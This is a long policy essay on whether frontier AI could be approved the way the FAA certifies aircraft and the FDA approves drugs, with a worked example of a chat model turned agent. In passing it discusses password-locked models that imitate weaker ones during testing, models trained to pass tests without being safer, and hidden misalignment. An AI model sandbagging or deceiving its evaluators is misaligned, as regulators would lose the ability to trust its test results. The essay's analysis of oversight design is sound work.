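As an illustration, if a developer runs a million test conversations with an AI model and sees no harmful answers, the rate is probably below three in a million. If the model handles a billion conversations a day, it could still give up to 3,000 harmful answers daily. To show that the rate was below one a day, the developer would need 3 billion test conversations with no harmful answers and a reliable way to check them all.

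These are upper limits, and the true rate may be zero. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback) warns that such cautious limits can backfire when used in later calculations and decisions, and recommends combining the test results with whatever else is known. A regulator can reasonably expect fewer surprises from the tenth drug in a well-understood family than from the first.

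AI developers can learn more from each test than whether the model passed. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates the probability that each test query would produce a bad answer, even if the model answered well when tested. The researchers take the ten queries with the highest probabilities, fit a line showing how the highest probability grows with the number of queries, and extend it to a larger number of queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse came within a factor of ten of the true risk.

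That is a real improvement on counting failures, but 90,000 queries is still far from a billion. The method also assumes that real users ask the same kinds of questions as the testers. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), which studied a different rare behaviour in 12 models, found that the estimated probabilities varied substantially with the model and the mix of prompts. Even a single query can be hard to show is safe. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that some queries produce a harmful answer only after 10,000 or more attempts, and offers a way to estimate such probabilities with less computation.

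### How aircraft engineers get past the limit

The target of one in a billion comes from a goal for the whole aircraft. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, all of an aircraft's systems together should cause less than one accident in 10 million flight hours. If about 100 different failures could cause a fatal accident on a large aircraft, each may happen only once in a billion hours.

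Engineers can't test for that directly, so they test components and calculate the rest. Showing that a component fails less than once in 100,000 hours takes about 300,000 hours of testing without a failure, which a manufacturer can divide among many copies. If the aircraft has two such components and needs only one, there is a problem only when both fail. The chance that both fail in the same hour is 1/100,000 × 1/100,000, or one in 10 billion.

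The multiplication is valid only if the two components fail independently. Ice or a maintenance mistake can disable both at once. If 1% of failures have a shared cause, both components fail together about once in 10 million hours, 100 times as often as the target allows. The FAA's older guidance document *AC 25.1309-1A* therefore lists isolating systems from each other and having a backup as separate principles, and says that one such principle is seldom adequate alone.

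The crew was the backup for MCAS. But the faulty sensor that activated MCAS also produced misleading cockpit warnings, so the same fault created the danger and made the pilots less likely to deal with it.

Independence is even harder to establish for software, because a programming mistake is present in every copy. Engineers have tried having separate teams write programs from the same specification and letting the programs vote. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 NASA paper by Butler and Finelli, considers three programs that each fail once in a million runs. If they run once a second and fail independently, two of them will fail together in about one hour in 100 million. If their failures aren't independent, the chance of two failing together in an hour could be anything from zero to about 1 in 100.

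Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson that tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. It ran 27 versions on a million inputs, and they failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. People who solve the same problem separately tend to find the same parts of it difficult. Butler and Finelli add that testing can reveal dependence between unreliable programs but can't prove independence between very reliable ones, because joint failures would be too rare to observe.

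Service history supplies part of the missing evidence. The projected 737 MAX fleet of 4,800 aircraft would fly 14.4 million hours a year. About two years without an accident caused by its systems would show that the fleet met the overall goal of one such accident in 10 million hours. Confirming a rate of one in a billion hours for a single type of failure would take about 208 years. New airliners also reuse much of what earlier ones have proved in service, but this helps only with the parts and conditions that stay the same, so it did not help with MCAS, which was new.

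Downer argues that calculations of a new airliner's reliability cannot work in principle but do work in practice, for reasons specific to aviation. If that is right, the calculations account for less of aviation's safety than they seem to.

### Whether safety cases can do the same for AI

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted the idea in 1965. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included safety cases in their safety frameworks, and that Britain's AI Security Institute made them a research topic in 2024.

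A safety case is attractive because it can draw on more than test results. A developer might argue that a model lacks the skill to cause a certain harm, so nobody needs to know how often it would try. This is the best way around the rule of three, because a few hard tests can reveal more about a skill than millions of ordinary conversations reveal about a rare failure. But the argument no longer holds once a successor model acquires the skill.

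Once a model has the skill, the developer has to argue that safeguards will hold. Suppose the model's own training, a filter on its answers and a monitor of user accounts each miss one harmful request in 100. Together they would miss one in a million if their failures were independent. But if the filter is a language model trained on similar data, a wording that gets past the model's training may well get past the filter too. Developers could measure how often their safeguards fail together, but, like Butler and Finelli's programmers, only while joint failures were common enough to see.

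Feakins and colleagues, who come from the older field of safety engineering, think AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" without enough of the method. AI researchers often treat a model as safe to release because its developer has looked for problems and found none. Engineers consider an aircraft safe because of decisions they made throughout its development, and test flights are only one part of the argument. A safety case for AI should therefore cover the choice of training data, the training methods, deployment and what happens afterwards. Their example applies this approach to two dangers, a model that helps with weapons of mass destruction and a model that only pretends to share its developer's aims.

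They also warn of "paper safety", in which writing a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise for approving what the company already wanted to do. The AI researcher Greenblatt has argued on similar grounds that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence rather than writing safety cases. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case consists largely of evidence about risk collected during development.

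Their remedy would improve the argument, but it wouldn't supply the missing numbers. They expect many of the quantitative methods of safety engineering to struggle with AI. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) explains that traditional safety cases depend on clear system boundaries, stable designs and known failure modes. Modern AI has none of these, because a model's abilities emerge unpredictably in training and its risks change when someone fine-tunes it or connects it to new tools. The paper proposes reusable templates that developers can update as a model changes.

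A safety case for AI can show a regulator which claims a release depends on and where the evidence is weak. It cannot yet justify a figure like a one-in-a-billion chance of failure, because nobody has measured failure rates for the parts of a model, which an engineer could then multiply together.

One advantage AI has over aircraft is how quickly it accumulates evidence from use. A model that handles a billion conversations a day completes 3 billion in three days, enough to put a very low upper bound on its failure rate if the developer can detect the failures. This evidence is useful for problems such as bad advice or biased answers, where the developer can correct the model after the first few cases, but it does not protect against a harm so large that a single case is unacceptable.

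### Two ways to be wrong

Since no test gives certainty, a regulator will sometimes approve a bad product and sometimes hold back a good one. Let p be the chance that a product is bad, a the chance that a bad product passes the test, and b the chance that a good one fails. If approving a bad product costs A and holding back a good one costs B, then:

Expected loss = p × a × A + (1 − p) × b × B

A stricter pass mark reduces the chance of approving a bad product but increases the chance of rejecting a good one. More testing can reduce both chances, but it takes time and money. The best pass mark therefore depends on how serious each error is relative to the other and on what share of the products submitted are bad.

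Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, applied this reasoning to drug trials. The usual threshold gives a useless drug a 2.5% chance of passing, whatever the disease. They calculated that this chance should be 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly and has no good treatment, but only 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer.

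Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) calculate how much proof to demand by weighing harms to health rather than financial costs. The harm of rejecting a good drug depends on the severity of the disease, which they measure from deaths and disability on a scale from 0 to 1. The harm of approving a useless drug comes from its side effects, which they put at 0.07 per patient whatever the disease. They also count harm during the trial, both to the patients who take a useless drug and to everyone who has to wait for a good one.

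| Disease | Severity | Best threshold | Patients in each half of the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 1,300 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 5.1% | 1,845 |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% | 2,387 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 2,414 |

Approving a useless drug harms a patient with pancreatic cancer about a tenth as much as rejecting one that works. Trials should also be smaller for deadlier diseases, because each extra month of recruitment leads to more deaths. In all five cases, a drug that works has a better than 98% chance of passing, compared with the 80% or 90% that sponsors usually plan for.

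The thresholds depend heavily on the assumption that half of all tested drugs work. If 60% work, the best threshold for pancreatic cancer rises to 51.2%. If only 10% work, the same formula gives a threshold of about 9% for a trial of the same size. If the FDA kept the 27.9% threshold in that case, about 72% of the drugs it approved would be useless. Montazerhodjat and Lo recommend replacing the 50/50 assumption where the FDA has better information.

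According to the UCLA Anderson Review, the FDA already adjusts its standards by judgement, and three UCLA researchers have designed a model that could make this more systematic. The agency has also issued guidance on Bayesian trials, which combine their results with earlier information. However, the blog post *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026) notes that the guidance's first proposed design approach still ties a trial to the conventional false-positive rate.

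For AI, nobody has estimates of p, A or B that both sides would accept. The formula is still useful because people have to state where they disagree when they use it. Someone who wants strict approval may think that dangerous models are common, that releasing one would do enormous damage, or that delaying good models would do little harm. Different evidence is relevant to each belief.

### The cost of waiting

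Critics of the FDA have argued since the 1970s that American patients suffer from a "drug lag". In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that the 1962 amendments had cut the number of new drugs by more than half and done patients more harm than good. Other researchers blamed part of the fall on a shortage of new scientific leads.

The standard example of harm from slow approval is the beta blocker, a type of heart drug. According to *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, the FDA approved propranolol in 1968, three years after Europe, and did not approve it for high blood pressure and angina until 1978. The article says experts estimate that this and related delays caused thousands of deaths a year, but it doesn't name the experts.

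The FDA also has a reason to err on the side of delay. Journalists can find the victims of a harmful drug it approves, but people who die because it held back a good one are harder to identify. FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015) calls these deaths an "invisible graveyard". A paper from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, likewise argues that fear of blame has made the agency too cautious. Both cite Montazerhodjat and Lo, whose results support this view for deadly diseases but suggest that the usual threshold is too lenient for several common, milder ones.

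Drug lag does real harm, but the FDA now reviews drugs much faster than it did in the early 1990s. Frances Kelsey's delay of thalidomide was also drug lag, and it spared thousands of American families from the birth defects the drug caused.

*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* applies the argument to AI. It responds to Kevin Hassett, an economic adviser to President Trump, who said the administration was considering requiring advanced models to be "proven safe", like a drug, before release. The article points out that a drug takes 10 to 15 years to develop, while AI models are often replaced in 10 to 15 months. It adds that a delay could slow the whole economy, because a general-purpose model, unlike a drug for one disease, can help with reading medical scans, detecting fraud, securing software and much else.

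The comparison of years with months exaggerates the problem, because most of those 10 to 15 years go on research and trials, not on the FDA's review. People also lose less from a delayed AI model if they can keep using the previous one, since they miss only the improvement. A patient with an untreatable disease has no previous drug to use. But even six months would be a long review in a field that moves this fast.

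An invented example shows how much the length of a review matters. Suppose a safe new model would bring $1 billion a month in benefits, a dangerous one would do $10 billion of damage, and a six-month review would catch half of the dangerous ones. The review is then worth its cost only if more than half of new models are dangerous. If the damage is $1 trillion, the review is worthwhile if just over 1% are dangerous. With the same $1 trillion of damage, a two-week review that caught the same share would be worthwhile if 0.1% were.

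Critics also expect approval to favour large firms, which can pay lawyers and survive a delay that would ruin a start-up. R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"*, a 2023 article by the same authors as the later one, adds that established companies would help shape the rules and could use them to raise their rivals' costs. It argues that developers update AI systems so often that many audits would be out of date before they were finished. The Cato Institute fears that officials would use approval to punish companies they disliked.

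Requiring approval only for the most capable models would spare most small firms, since few can afford to build one. It would still burden a newcomer trying to catch up with Anthropic or OpenAI, where more competition would matter most. The objection about updates is strongest if every change needs a new approval. If only important changes need one, a company may present an important change as minor, as Boeing did with MCAS.

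### What approval produces

The AI Now Institute accepts that FDA rules hinder competition between drug companies, but argues that the approval process also produces knowledge. It cites the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski's point that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. A company that must prove its case before selling anything will pay for research it might otherwise avoid.

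Markets are bad at revealing a product's dangers because a company that finds dangers in its own product could lose sales. Customers also can't easily tell a careful company from a careless one, so being careful may not be profitable. The FDA still received the failed antidepressant trials that journals left out, because it could refuse approval to a company that withheld them.

Approval can also create trust. AI Now argues that the FDA turned a trade full of quack remedies into an industry whose products people will travel to the United States to get. One careless company can damage an industry's reputation, so careful companies gain from a rule that binds everyone. AI Now thinks fines have less effect because large technology firms treat them as a normal expense.

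The reply is convincing when a company could produce the evidence but would rather not. It is weaker when nobody knows how to produce the evidence, as with hidden misalignment. A requirement might encourage companies to invent better tests, as the 1962 law encouraged better trials, but doctors already knew how to run a controlled trial by then. A government that demanded proof no known method can provide would in effect ban the product or encourage companies to submit paperwork that doesn't show it is safe.

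AI Now also wants developers to show that their products work, since a regulator can't weigh risks against benefits that nobody has measured. Critics who say that people die because of delays likewise need evidence of what a new model would have done for people in the meantime.

### Irreversible harm and people who did not choose

A regulator that holds back a good product can approve it later, though that won't help people who died waiting. Some mistaken approvals can't be reversed. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can keep a copy, and no later order will recall them all. When a release is irreversible and better evidence is coming, waiting has a value that the simple formula leaves out. If no new evidence is coming, waiting longer only adds to the harm from delay.

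The formula fails if someone enters an infinite harm. Feakins and colleagues point out that even a negligible chance of human extinction would then outweigh any benefit, and no advanced model could ever be released. They suggest a principle from British safety law, which requires the people responsible to reduce a risk until further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. This gives developers something practical to do, but if the harm is infinite, no effort is disproportionate. Somebody still has to decide what chance of catastrophe is low enough, and the developer shouldn't decide that for everyone else.

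The case for lenient drug thresholds also depends on who bears the risk. A patient with pancreatic cancer can refuse a doubtful drug, and one who takes it gets both the side effects and any benefit. AI Now distinguishes the users of an AI system from the people it is used on, such as job applicants whom an employer screens with it. If a model helped someone release a dangerous pathogen, the victims might never have used AI. They would have borne the risk without being asked for their consent, while other people got most of the benefit.

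A government should also weigh the interests of people who have no say in a delay, such as patients who might benefit from a drug that a better model would help discover. But a government that lets adults take risks with their own health usually demands more proof before it lets a company impose a similar risk on strangers. By that standard, it could allow a chatbot that sometimes gives its users poor advice but hold back a model that might help someone start an epidemic, even if the expected number of people harmed were the same.

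## Which features could be used for AI

An AI regulator could adopt individual practices from the FAA and the FDA. Several of these practices each prevent a known failure and could work for AI models under certain conditions. *Certified Safe* still has the most detailed plan for combining them.

### A procedure modelled on aircraft certification

*Certified Safe* describes a hypothetical Federal AI Administration whose approval developers would need before training any model with more than 10^26 computing operations. In the application, the developer would describe the model, the security of the data centre and the safety measures during training, and predict how well the model will do on particular tests at several points during training. If a partly trained model did much better than predicted, the developer would have to tighten its precautions, and the regulator could halt the training.

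The closest precedent for this step is the FDA's power to block a drug's first trial in humans. The AI step comes so early because thieves could steal a finished model, or its developer could use it internally, before anyone had decided whether to release it.

During the months of training, the developer and the regulator would write a certification basis, which lists the requirements the model must meet, and plan tests for each one. The developer would then run the tests, and the regulator would repeat some of them and decide whether the model met each requirement. If the model failed a requirement, the developer could either change the model and repeat a large share of the tests or ask for approval for a narrower use. If the regulator approved the model, the developer would receive a deployment card listing the permitted uses, and any other use would be illegal. The developer would then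 have to retest the model periodically, report incidents and admit inspectors.

The documents come from aviation, but the division of labour is closer to the FDA's, since government staff would make the findings.

*Certified Safe* acknowledges that probably no one can yet write a complete list of requirements or reliably show that a model meets them, and that secret internal use would probably be hard to detect. The threshold would also go out of date. In 2024 it cost more than $150 million to train a model with the capabilities that 10^26 operations would produce, and *Certified Safe* cites a forecast that the cost would fall to $1 million by 2028, partly because developers learn to do more with less computation. A fixed threshold would then miss dangerous models, so a regulator would also need to assess what models can do.

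A later proposal, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), would first require companies to notify the government of large training runs, then require risk assessments, and perhaps eventually prior approval. This would give officials time to learn before they had to decide anything. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) considers whether American courts would allow licensing, and argues that an approval procedure has enough legal safeguards for developers even if the First Amendment protects language models.

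The AI Now Institute thinks the FDA's approach suits finished applications better than the general models underneath them, because nobody can list in advance all the harms a general model might cause. A regulator can test how well a program reads medical scans, since that is its stated job. *Certified Safe* replies that regulating only applications would miss two dangers of the model itself, theft and internal deployment. Both points are sound, and they suggest approving a model for stated uses instead of declaring it safe in general.

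### What AI could take from drug trials

Drug sponsors specify the main outcome and what counts as success in advance so that they cannot pick a flattering measure later. Before testing, an AI developer could likewise specify which results would mean its model had crossed a threshold, and it should also state what would make a result invalid. Anthropic's reasons for calling its test of covert influence campaigns inconclusive would have been more convincing if it had given them before seeing the scores.

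*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) recommends that, before deciding whether to deploy, developers register the harms they will test for, the failure rate they want to be able to detect, how they will choose the test cases, and how the results will determine the decision. Stating the rate stops a developer from presenting a small test as strong reassurance. By the rule of three, a developer that commits to detecting failures as rare as 1 in 10,000 would need to run about 30,000 tests.

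*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological dangers, asks developers which results would have changed their conclusion. For full credit, they must also state whether they had registered that interpretation beforehand, either publicly or with a credible third party. Mowshowitz asked Anthropic much the same question about its threshold for new biological weapons. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a reporting checklist, asks whether a test's designers publicly registered their plan before building the test.

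Researchers have shown that they can set the terms of a test before the model exists. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) addresses the problem of scientists trying different language models and settings until they get the result they want. The researchers first tried their method on 14 existing models. On March 25, 2026, they registered the data, the 11 settings, the rules for excluding answers and the kinds of future model that would qualify. They then tested six models released later, and counted only the first as the formal confirmation.

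Tests of dangerous abilities are harder to specify so far in advance, because most AI benchmarks become too easy within a few years. Developers would need to be able to amend a test plan until they see the results, giving a dated reason for each change. Their safety frameworks, which California law makes binding on large developers, already set thresholds in advance but leave much of the interpretation until the results are in.

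A fixed plan is of limited use if the developer can run several tests and report only one. The FDA knew about the failed antidepressant trials because companies had to register every trial with it. A register is even more important for AI, because a test that takes hours is easier to repeat than a trial that takes years. Suppose a dangerous model has a 20% chance of looking safe on each version of a test. If the versions are independent, a developer that tries ten of them has an 89% chance of getting at least one safe result. It might report only that result in good faith, having persuaded itself that the other tests were badly set up.

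Engineers test models constantly during development, so a register of every test would be unusable. A workable rule would let a developer cite only registered evaluations when arguing for release, and would require it to disclose any other result that suggests the model might reach a threshold. Some entries would have to stay confidential because details of the test could help an attacker. Neither California's law nor the European code creates a public register of evaluations like the one for drug trials.

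FDA statisticians also repeat a sponsor's analysis using data on individual patients. For AI, the equivalent of that data would be the transcripts of what the model did, the program that scored them, and the runs the developer threw out.

An AI regulator could go further than the FDA, which cannot rerun a three-year trial. *Certified Safe* proposes giving officials full access to the trained model so that they could repeat any experiment without telling the developer which ones they had chosen. They would also build up a private collection of tests. This secrecy would make it harder for a developer to train a model to do well on the tests without making it safer. The regulator would need very good security, since anyone who broke into its computers might find model weights or instructions for making weapons. Government institutes now test models under agreements that do not routinely give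 them all the raw results of a developer's own tests.

Reanalysis doesn't help if the evidence is false. *Certified Safe* gives the example of Volkswagen, which fitted 11 million vehicles with devices that reduced emissions only during laboratory tests. A developer could do something similar with a "password-locked" model, which imitates a weaker model unless the user supplies a password. The developer could also test one model and sell another, so inspectors would have to compare the file it tested with the one running on its servers.

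The Volkswagen fraud came out when an employee defied supervisors and told regulators about the devices. AI inspectors will probably need similar help from employees, particularly to discover secret internal use. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for a "right to warn" the public. California's law now protects some employees who report catastrophic dangers and forbids developers from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

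A fine of $1 million is small for a company that spends far more on one model. Refusing or delaying the next approval would hurt more. *Certified Safe* argues that frontier developers release models so often that losing the regulator's trust would do them serious harm, while Boeing seldom needs a new type certificate. But the threat would have to be credible. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an index of how governments handle frontier AI, sensibly looks for records of actual intervention as well as legal powers to suspend or withdraw a system.

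### What AI could take from aircraft certification

Before Boeing finishes designing a new aircraft, it knows which regulations the aircraft must meet. Anthropic had no such list of requirements when the government forced Fable off the market. Agreeing on the requirements early protects the company from arbitrary demands and makes it harder for officials to lower the standard later to rescue an expensive project.

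The FAA's requirements can be precise. A twin-engine airliner that has climbed 400 feet after take-off must be able to keep climbing at a gradient of at least 1.2%, and its emergency lights must work for at least ten minutes after an emergency landing. The FAA added 32 special conditions for the novel features of the Airbus A380. *Certified Safe* suggests adding similar conditions for AI models with unusual abilities. For example, a model that can browse the internet by itself might have to obey the instructions that websites give to automated visitors.

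*Certified Safe* calls for AI requirements that are specific enough to test and comprehensive enough to guarantee safety. These aims conflict, because a list of precise tests will miss dangers nobody has thought of. The paper suggests that early lists might rely more on broad principles. That is probably unavoidable, but people will argue about what counts as complying with a broad principle, and the list is supposed to prevent those arguments.

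*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) is more optimistic, citing DO-178, the aviation industry's software standard, as proof that verifiable, quantitative safety thresholds are possible for very complex systems. The standard is a weaker precedent than that, because it requires programmers to trace code back to requirements and test it, with more rigour for more critical software, but does not measure how often the finished program fails. Butler and Finelli argued that nobody could measure failure rates as low as aviation needs. Nor can anyone trace an AI model's weights, which produce its behaviour, to requirements line by line. AI regulators can copy the practice of agreeing on a list more easily than aviation's numerical thresholds.

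In principle, the FAA reserves some findings for its own staff. An AI regulator could likewise decide for itself whether a model helps people make weapons, whether it can escape human control, and whether an unfamiliar safeguard works. Company employees could handle routine matters, such as whether an updated model still passes last year's tests. The regulator would need experts in the reserved subjects, or it might end up delegating whatever it understood least, as the FAA did with the Boeing 747-400's flight management system. A law could prevent this by naming findings that the regulator may not delegate. No AI regulator currently makes such findings before a model is released.

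If a regulator delegates, it should choose the delegates itself, and the company should need the regulator's consent to dismiss or reassign them. The delegates should also be able to call the regulator without asking a manager. Even these measures might not have been enough at Boeing, where the representatives who knew that a test pilot had responded slowly to MCAS apparently did not tell the FAA. Delegates who assess AI would therefore also need a duty to report any result that contradicts an assumption in the safety argument, and protection when they report one.

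Nobody uses such delegates for AI yet, because no agency has approval power to delegate. The closest equivalent is Anthropic's promise to give evaluators such as METR employee-level access, but Anthropic can withdraw that promise.

Outside evaluators could do the work instead, provided the developer does not pick them. In *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists objects that claims about AI safety rest entirely on tests by the companies or by assessors they selected. It proposes an independent body to accredit and fund evaluators. This would remove the weakness exposed by the PIP breast implant scandal, in which the manufacturer chose and paid the body that certified its implants.

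Under an older proposal, "regulatory markets", developers would have to buy oversight from competing private regulators. *Certified Safe* doubts that a handful of developers could support such a market. It also warns that private regulators would have little reason to share what they learned, and that more firms would hold sensitive information about models.

A government can also use a company's expertise and still make the finding itself. In October 2026 Scale AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers, published the DualChem test through a partnership with the US government's AI centre. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), the test should help agencies determine how risky a model is in chemistry. The test provides evidence, and officials can still decide which score is acceptable.

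### A chat assistant that becomes an agent

Boeing did not repeat its failure analysis after it quadrupled the power of MCAS. AI developers can change a product even more drastically without altering the model.

A company applies to release a model called Alder as a chat assistant. One requirement is that fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations contain a seriously harmful mistake. In tests, Alder makes such a mistake in 1 of every 10,000 replies. An average conversation has five replies, so about 1 conversation in 2,000 contains one, which meets the requirement. Alder's deployment card allows text conversations without tools, in which a person reads each reply before it has any effect.

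Six months later the company connects Alder to a web browser, an email account and a program that runs code, and lets it work alone for up to 20 hours. A long task takes 2,000 steps. If each step has the same 1 in 10,000 risk of a harmful mistake, independently of the others, about 18% of such tasks will include one, 180 times the limit for conversations. The user was Alder's backup, as the pilots were for MCAS, but no longer reads each step before it takes effect.

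The deployment card should therefore state what forces a new assessment. Alder's card has three triggers:

- the model can act on anything outside the conversation;
- it can work unsupervised for more than twice as long as in the last assessment;
- further training raises its score on an agreed test above the range that the regulator assessed.

A delegate can check each of these without deciding whether the change is "significant". The browser alone is enough to trigger a new assessment, in which the work might be divided as follows.

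| Finding | Who signs it | What the regulator sees |
|---|---|---|
| The change goes beyond the deployment card | The company's delegate, before anyone uses the new version, even internally | The tools, their permissions and the longest unsupervised run |
| Alder still meets the old requirements in ordinary conversation | The delegate | Results from a repeated sample of the earlier tests |
| The logs record everything Alder does | The delegate | Logs of runs that the regulator selects |
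| Alder's new tools do not make it seriously useful to attackers | The regulator | The model itself, and the results of the regulator's private tests |
| Alder stops when told to and stays within its permissions | The regulator | Transcripts of all long test tasks, including discarded runs |
| Harmful mistakes on long tasks are rare enough | The regulator | The same transcripts, the scoring program and the plan registered beforehand |

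The regulator then decides on release and, if it approves, issues a new card.

In this case the assessment would find the problem quickly. With a failure rate of 18%, there is a 99% chance that at least one of the first 24 tasks will go wrong. The company could then apply for a more limited use, such as one-hour tasks in which a person approves every email.

Proving a better version was safe would take longer. To show that fewer than 1 in 1,000 tasks went wrong, the company would need 3,000 tasks without a harmful mistake, or 60,000 hours of work if each took the full 20 hours. A thousand copies of Alder could finish that in 60 hours, an advantage aircraft makers don't have. Somebody would still have to check six million steps. The company would probably use another AI model for this, and the regulator would have to find out how many mistakes that model missed.

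Without the triggers, the change could go unnoticed even if everyone were honest. The company would announce new features for an approved product. Alder's weights would be unchanged, and the old test results would still be accurate for conversations. The delegate would have no finding to sign, and the regulator might first hear about the tools from the company's advertising or from a victim. California's law requires a new report for a new or substantially modified model, but a company could argue that adding tools doesn't modify the model.

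Triggers can also fail if the company makes changes gradually. Five successive 90% increases in the length of unsupervised work would each stay below the doubling limit, but together they would multiply that length by almost 25. Each new version must therefore be compared with the last version the regulator assessed, not the last one released. If the company allows customers to add their own tools, the card must also cover those tools.

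But very sensitive triggers could delay urgent repairs. *Certified Safe* would let a model stay in use while its developer retrained it to fix a safety problem, as long as the developer notified the regulator and, for larger changes, repeated some of the tests. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) is stricter and would require authorisation for each deployment, based on five criteria that include risk, human control and how easily outsiders can audit the system. Under that scheme Alder's new job would need its own approval from the start, but a general-purpose model with thousands of business customers could need thousands of authorisations.

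### Who would judge the evidence

All of these features depend on a regulator whose staff can tell good evidence from bad. For example, a registered test plan offers little protection if nobody at the agency can recognize that the test is too easy.

The US government's centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is very small for such a job. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (Associated Press, carried by ABC News, 2026). If each specialist costs $400,000 a year, including computing and overheads, the budget would pay for 25 people. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had more than 40, and critics thought it was understaffed.

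CAISI has also been unstable. The government hired a director in April 2026 and dismissed them within days. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*), and the head of CAISI's parent institute has been acting director since. The centre has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some observers hope this will bring the centre more money and attention, while critics fear that officials will soften its findings to please the industry. A regulator that answered to politicians in this way could lose its independence even if no developer put pressure on it.

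Congress has considered giving the centre more money. In June the House science committee approved a bill that would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that insufficient and proposed $100 million. He also proposed removing a cap on how many technical experts the centre could hire, but withdrew both amendments, saying nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. That depends heavily on whether Congress wants it to advise developers or to approve their models.

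In October the British government announced an additional £120 million ($161 million) for its AI Security Institute and £100 million for a new laboratory for AI and biosecurity, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Money may not be the institute's main difficulty. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes it as being in a delicate position as calls for regulation grow louder. Developers now let the institute test their models voluntarily, but they might be less open with an agency that could refuse a release, so a regulator would need a legal right to the information they now share.

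These sums are tiny compared with what the FDA spends. In 2024 the agency planned to spend $4.6 billion on the safety of medical products, more than half of it from company fees. An AI regulator would need far less, because only a few companies build frontier models, while the FDA oversees about 30,000 medical products. Fees could easily cover the cost. The FDA negotiates its deadlines with the companies that pay its fees, but the government should set fees for AI companies without negotiating the regulator's deadlines with them.

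The usual objection is that the best experts work for the companies, and no realistic budget will change that. *Certified Safe* cites figures showing that about 5% of people with doctorates in AI work in government, compared with about 9% of all doctorate holders. In a 2020 survey, people with AI doctorates ranked government below industry and universities for career growth, colleagues and freedom to pursue their own interests. Downer's account of the FAA suggests a deeper problem, which is that some of the knowledge needed to judge a technology comes only from building it.

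*Certified Safe* responds that few frontier models would need approval at once and that academics could help with particular projects. It adds that a regulator would see confidential results from every developer, so it could learn things that no single company knew. The paper also suggests that trusted developers could take over much of the work, so that only senior officials would need rare skills. This is less persuasive, because the FAA tried something similar with Boeing, and the agency's certification engineers missed the redesign of MCAS.

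The objection also assumes that a regulator must know as much as the developer. Frances Kelsey did not know more about thalidomide than the company that wanted to sell it, but she could see that the company's data were incomplete. Government staff could likewise recognise some gaps in an AI developer's case. Judging a case that looks complete is much harder, especially when it concerns hidden misalignment, for which even developers have no settled test.

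## Where the comparison with aircraft and drugs fails

Better staff would not solve every problem, because AI models differ from drugs and aircraft in ways that limit what approval can achieve. Daniel Carpenter, the political scientist who studied the FDA's deadlines, co-wrote *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024), which identifies the conditions the FDA relies on and compares them with frontier AI. The paper concludes that simply copying drug approval would suit frontier AI badly, but it doesn't rule out a better-adapted version.

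### What the FDA can take for granted

Every tablet of a drug contains the same molecule, so researchers can pool results from thousands of patients as evidence about one product. Most of the dangers are also familiar. For example, scientists have studied liver damage from drugs for decades, doctors can detect it, and trials are often large enough to estimate how common it is. It is also hard to develop a drug in secret, because a company has to register it with the FDA before testing it on people and will sell little of it unless doctors prescribe it and insurers pay.

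Carpenter and Ezell think frontier AI meets these conditions poorly. The product is hard to define because other companies can train a model further or build it into a larger program. Either step may change the model's risks, and there is no settled rule for when the result counts as a new product. These companies may also know too little about the model to test it properly, because its developer keeps many details secret.

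The harm from AI is also unusually uncertain. Economists distinguish risks with known probabilities from cases where people can list the possible outcomes but can't say how likely each one is. With AI, people may not even be able to list all the outcomes. Carpenter and Ezell point out that financial stress tests before the 2008 crisis did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. AI testers can likewise look only for dangers they have thought of.

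Drug regulators have also been surprised, for example by thalidomide's effect on unborn children. They could then check later drugs for the same effect, because every drug acts on the same human body. But a new AI model may have abilities that no earlier model had.

Some harms from AI, such as an epidemic, could spread across borders. Strict rules in one country give limited protection if a laboratory elsewhere follows weak ones. Carpenter and Ezell therefore think international agreement matters far more for AI than for medicine.

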